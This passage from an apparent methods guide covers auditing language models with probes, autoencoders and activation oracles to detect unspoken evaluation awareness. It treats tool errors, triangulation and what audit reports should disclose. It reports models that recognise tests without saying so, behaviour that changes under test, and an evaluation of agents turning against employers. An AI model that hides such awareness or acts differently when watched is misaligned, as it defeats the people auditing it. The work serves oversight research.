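Tools that read the same layer will all miss a state that is readable only at another layer. In the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA and SAE on the same layer. If they had chosen a later layer, both tools might have missed the general idea of reward-model bias, and an auditor could have mistaken the two misses for independent evidence that the idea was absent.

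Shared training text has a similar effect. Two NLAs that start from the same summaries can repeat the same mistakes, and their reconstruction scores may not reveal them. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, the source of the Carthage experiments, an NLA that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Probes can also share mistakes if their examples of tests all come from the same few benchmarks.

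Auditors can easily overlook the effect of the labelling model. The same company's model may write the summaries for an NLA, name the SAE's features and judge whether the two agree. If it classifies every neat, artificial story as a test, it will report agreement even when both tools have detected only a neat story. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the choice of labelling models can affect scores. For the most important features of an SAE for Pythia-1.4B, label scores averaged 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them, and 0.669 when the models swapped roles.

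### Common conflicts and what to try next

When sources disagree, an auditor can usually learn more from one well-chosen test than from another reading by the same tools.

| Conflict | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The description mentions a state, but the probe doesn't detect it | The verbalizer inferred the state from the text or made it up; the probe learned from unsuitable examples; the information isn't linearly readable | Give a similar model the text without activations, and train a new probe at the same layer on matched examples |
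| The probe detects a state, but the description omits it | The probe tracks a correlate such as format; the verbalizer leaves the state out | Run the probe on prompts where format and label come apart, and steer the state to see whether the verbalizer ever mentions it |
| Both detect it, but an intervention changes nothing | The model doesn't use the information; the layer or token is wrong; other components compensate; both tools made the same error | Repeat the intervention where the model is known to use such a state, then try other layers and tokens |
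| The intervention works, but people dispute the description | Several descriptions predict the same effect; the push adds content of its own | Find a case where the rival descriptions predict different results |
| Two verbalizers disagree | They had different prompts or training; one is guessing | Sample each repeatedly, give each an activation from another prompt, and test the disputed claim with a probe |

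In the first conflict, the probe may mislead even though its arithmetic is simple. A probe for evaluation awareness may have learned to recognise multiple-choice questions, and its low score on a conversational transcript would then be weak evidence about whether the model represents the transcript as a test. Devbunova's first probe, for example, classified none of the conversational "test" prompts as tests. The text-only comparison is often the quickest check to run.

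The second conflict is common because verbalizers leave out a lot. In another of Dingeto's toy settings, probes could read certain details 55% to 72% of the time, but the NLA stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva found the same problem in activation oracles. An omission is therefore a poor reason to reject a probe's result. A better reason would be that the probe also gives high scores to real requests in benchmark format.

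In the third conflict, the auditor should keep the claim that the information is present but withhold the claim that the model uses it. An intervention can also succeed when a probe fails. Donnelly and colleagues used a direction based on the difference between prompts that openly described a test and prompts that openly described real use. Pushing activations towards the test side raised the share of responses containing the sign from 5% to 41% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.2%. But as a probe, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485 on four benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing.

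One possible explanation is that the direction represents being told about a test, whereas this model usually recognised tests from exam-like questions. Another is that the researchers pushed at six layers but read from only one. Either way, a direction that controls a behaviour is not necessarily a good detector of the state that normally causes it.

The fourth conflict is about content. To settle it, an auditor needs a situation where the rival descriptions predict different choices, because repeating the successful intervention won't settle it. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, an instruction to earn as little reward as possible would create such a situation.

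Some disagreement between verbalizers is normal. When Denamganaï gave the same activations to an NLA and an activation oracle, only a minority of the concepts in their answers appeared in both. One verbalizer may also fail to do what the auditor asked. Some oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on large amounts of text produced attempted reconstructions of the preceding words instead of answering a question about hints.

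An auditor can't settle the disagreement by asking an oracle how confident it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on four oracles whose task was to name a secret word. The oracles' numerical ratings of their confidence gave no useful signal. When the auditor could list the possible answers, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement among 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence, after the researchers had tuned it on five known words. Agreement measures how reliably the oracle repeats an answer. An oracle that always infers a test from formal prose will give that answer in all 20 samples, even when it is wrong, so the auditor needs to calibrate the method on cases like those in the audit.

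### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

A tool's failure to flag a problem is reassuring only if the tool would probably have flagged a real one. In the invented example, each tool misses 40% of true cases, so the probability of a problem falls from 10% to 4.5% if one tool flags nothing, and to about 2% if both flag nothing and their misses are independent. Real tools may be much worse. For Donnelly and colleagues' organism, the median AUROC was 0.66 for the best probe reading, 0.72 for the best Jacobian lens reading and 0.63 for the best oracle reading. On one of the four benchmarks, none of the three was clearly better than chance.

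If a probe has an AUROC of 0.66 and its scores for true and false cases follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of false cases will flag only about 15% of true ones. If a case had a 10% probability of being true beforehand, that probability rises only to 24% when the probe flags it and falls only to 9% when it doesn't. An auditor might do worse, because the researchers picked the best readings after comparing them with the labels.

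These results may not apply to every kind of suspicion, because the sign is an imperfect label for it. The sign appeared most often on prompts where the original Qwen had said it was answering a test question (a correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often than usual where Qwen had said someone was evaluating its intentions (−0.09). On a test of whether an agent turns against its employer, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of responses, even when the agent was told in the system prompt that it was being evaluated. The organism is therefore better evidence about recognising test questions than about suspecting that a crime is staged, and nobody knows whether the tools would detect the second kind of suspicion more or less reliably.

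A model's failure to mention something is no more reassuring than a tool's failure to detect it. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. During the interactions, Opus 4.6 had mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who looked only at these spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. The later question may have led the models to notice something they had missed at the time, so the gap between the two rates is not an exact measure of silent awareness.

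When a tool doesn't flag a state, that is useful evidence of the state's absence only if the auditor has shown that the tool detects the same kind of state in similar transcripts, at the layer and tokens in question. If the tool flagged 95% of cases where the state was present and 5% of cases where it was absent, the lack of a flag would lower the probability of the state from 10% to about 0.6%. No tool for detecting a released model's unspoken suspicions has demonstrated that accuracy. Optimising a model or its outputs against a tool generally makes the tool less informative, because it can remove the signs the tool detects without removing the problem.

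### How other fields combine evidence

Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for a rare disease, because even a good test can produce more false positives than true ones. In HIV testing, laboratories follow up a positive screening result with a test of a different design. Repeating the first test might repeat its error, since whatever in the blood caused the false result would still be there. For the same reason, running an NLA on ten more tokens is less informative than using a method that can fail in a different way.

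However, researchers can estimate a medical test's error rates by using it on people whose diagnosis is already known. Auditors have to use model organisms instead, and a tool may look better on these than it is because planted traits are often unusually easy to read.

Epidemiologists use the term "triangulation" for combining studies whose likely biases are unrelated or, ideally, point in opposite directions. For example, mothers who smoke during pregnancy tend to have lighter babies, but families in which someone smokes may also differ in income or diet. Researchers can compare the effect of the mother's smoking with that of the father's. If family circumstances explained the whole difference, the two effects should look similar. An auditor can apply the same reasoning by trying a tool for detecting tests on both disguised tests and real requests in benchmark format. A tool that responds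 to format should err in opposite directions, missing the disguised tests and flagging the real requests as tests.

Šekrst and Geld give an older example, the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed the ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and the horse failed, because it had been reacting to the questioners' posture. More correct answers under the original conditions would not have shown that the horse could do arithmetic, just as more agreement on BBH would not have shown that the tools were detecting anything beyond its first word.

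### What an audit report should disclose

Šekrst and Geld ask for separate fields for identifying a state and explaining it, a known error rate, and a label of "hypothesis" on any explanation that hasn't passed an intervention check. The report should apply the error rate only to checkable claims, since claims about the model's thinking may have a higher or lower one.

One overall error rate can also hide large differences between words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an NLA described how activations changed after a model was fine-tuned to have a secret word. False mentions of most words were rare, but for one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secrets. Even if "book" appeared in every description of the model with that secret, a mention would multiply the odds that "book" was the secret by only 2.5.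 A report that relies on descriptions mentioning a test should therefore state how often the same verbalizer mentions tests when there isn't one.

Readers also need enough information to judge whether the evidence is independent and whether the auditor selected it:

- **The tools:** which model each tool started from, its training text, its layer, and which models wrote its labels and graded its output. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an auditor will often apply a verbalizer to a fine-tuned copy of the model it was trained on, because training a new one would cost more than the audit. The report should say so and show that the verbalizer still works on the copy.
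- **The search:** every tool, question, token range and threshold the auditor tried, including those that found nothing.
- **The comparisons:** results for text without activations, activations from other prompts, and real requests that look like tests.
- **The interventions:** the prediction made beforehand, the size of the change, the effect of random changes, and whether the output remained coherent. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a changed answer only if the model still produced a valid "True" or "False".
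- **The probabilities:** the starting estimate and any assumption about independent errors. With a prior of 1% instead of 10%, two independent flags in the invented example give 59%, not 94%.

The case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian shows what such an entry might look like.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifying claim | The activations represent Russian before the reply begins |
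| Explanation | The model replies in Russian because it takes the user to be a native Russian speaker |
| Evidence from the NLA | Descriptions mention Russian before the word "vodka" appears; across five transcripts with different target languages, mentions of other foreign languages stay near zero |
| Outside checks | The reply is still in Russian after "champagne" replaces "vodka"; investigators later found faulty training data that could cause such switches |
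| Not tested | Whether weakening the state prevents the switch; whether the state concerns the user or the language of the coming reply |
| Status | Identifying claim supported; explanation still a hypothesis |
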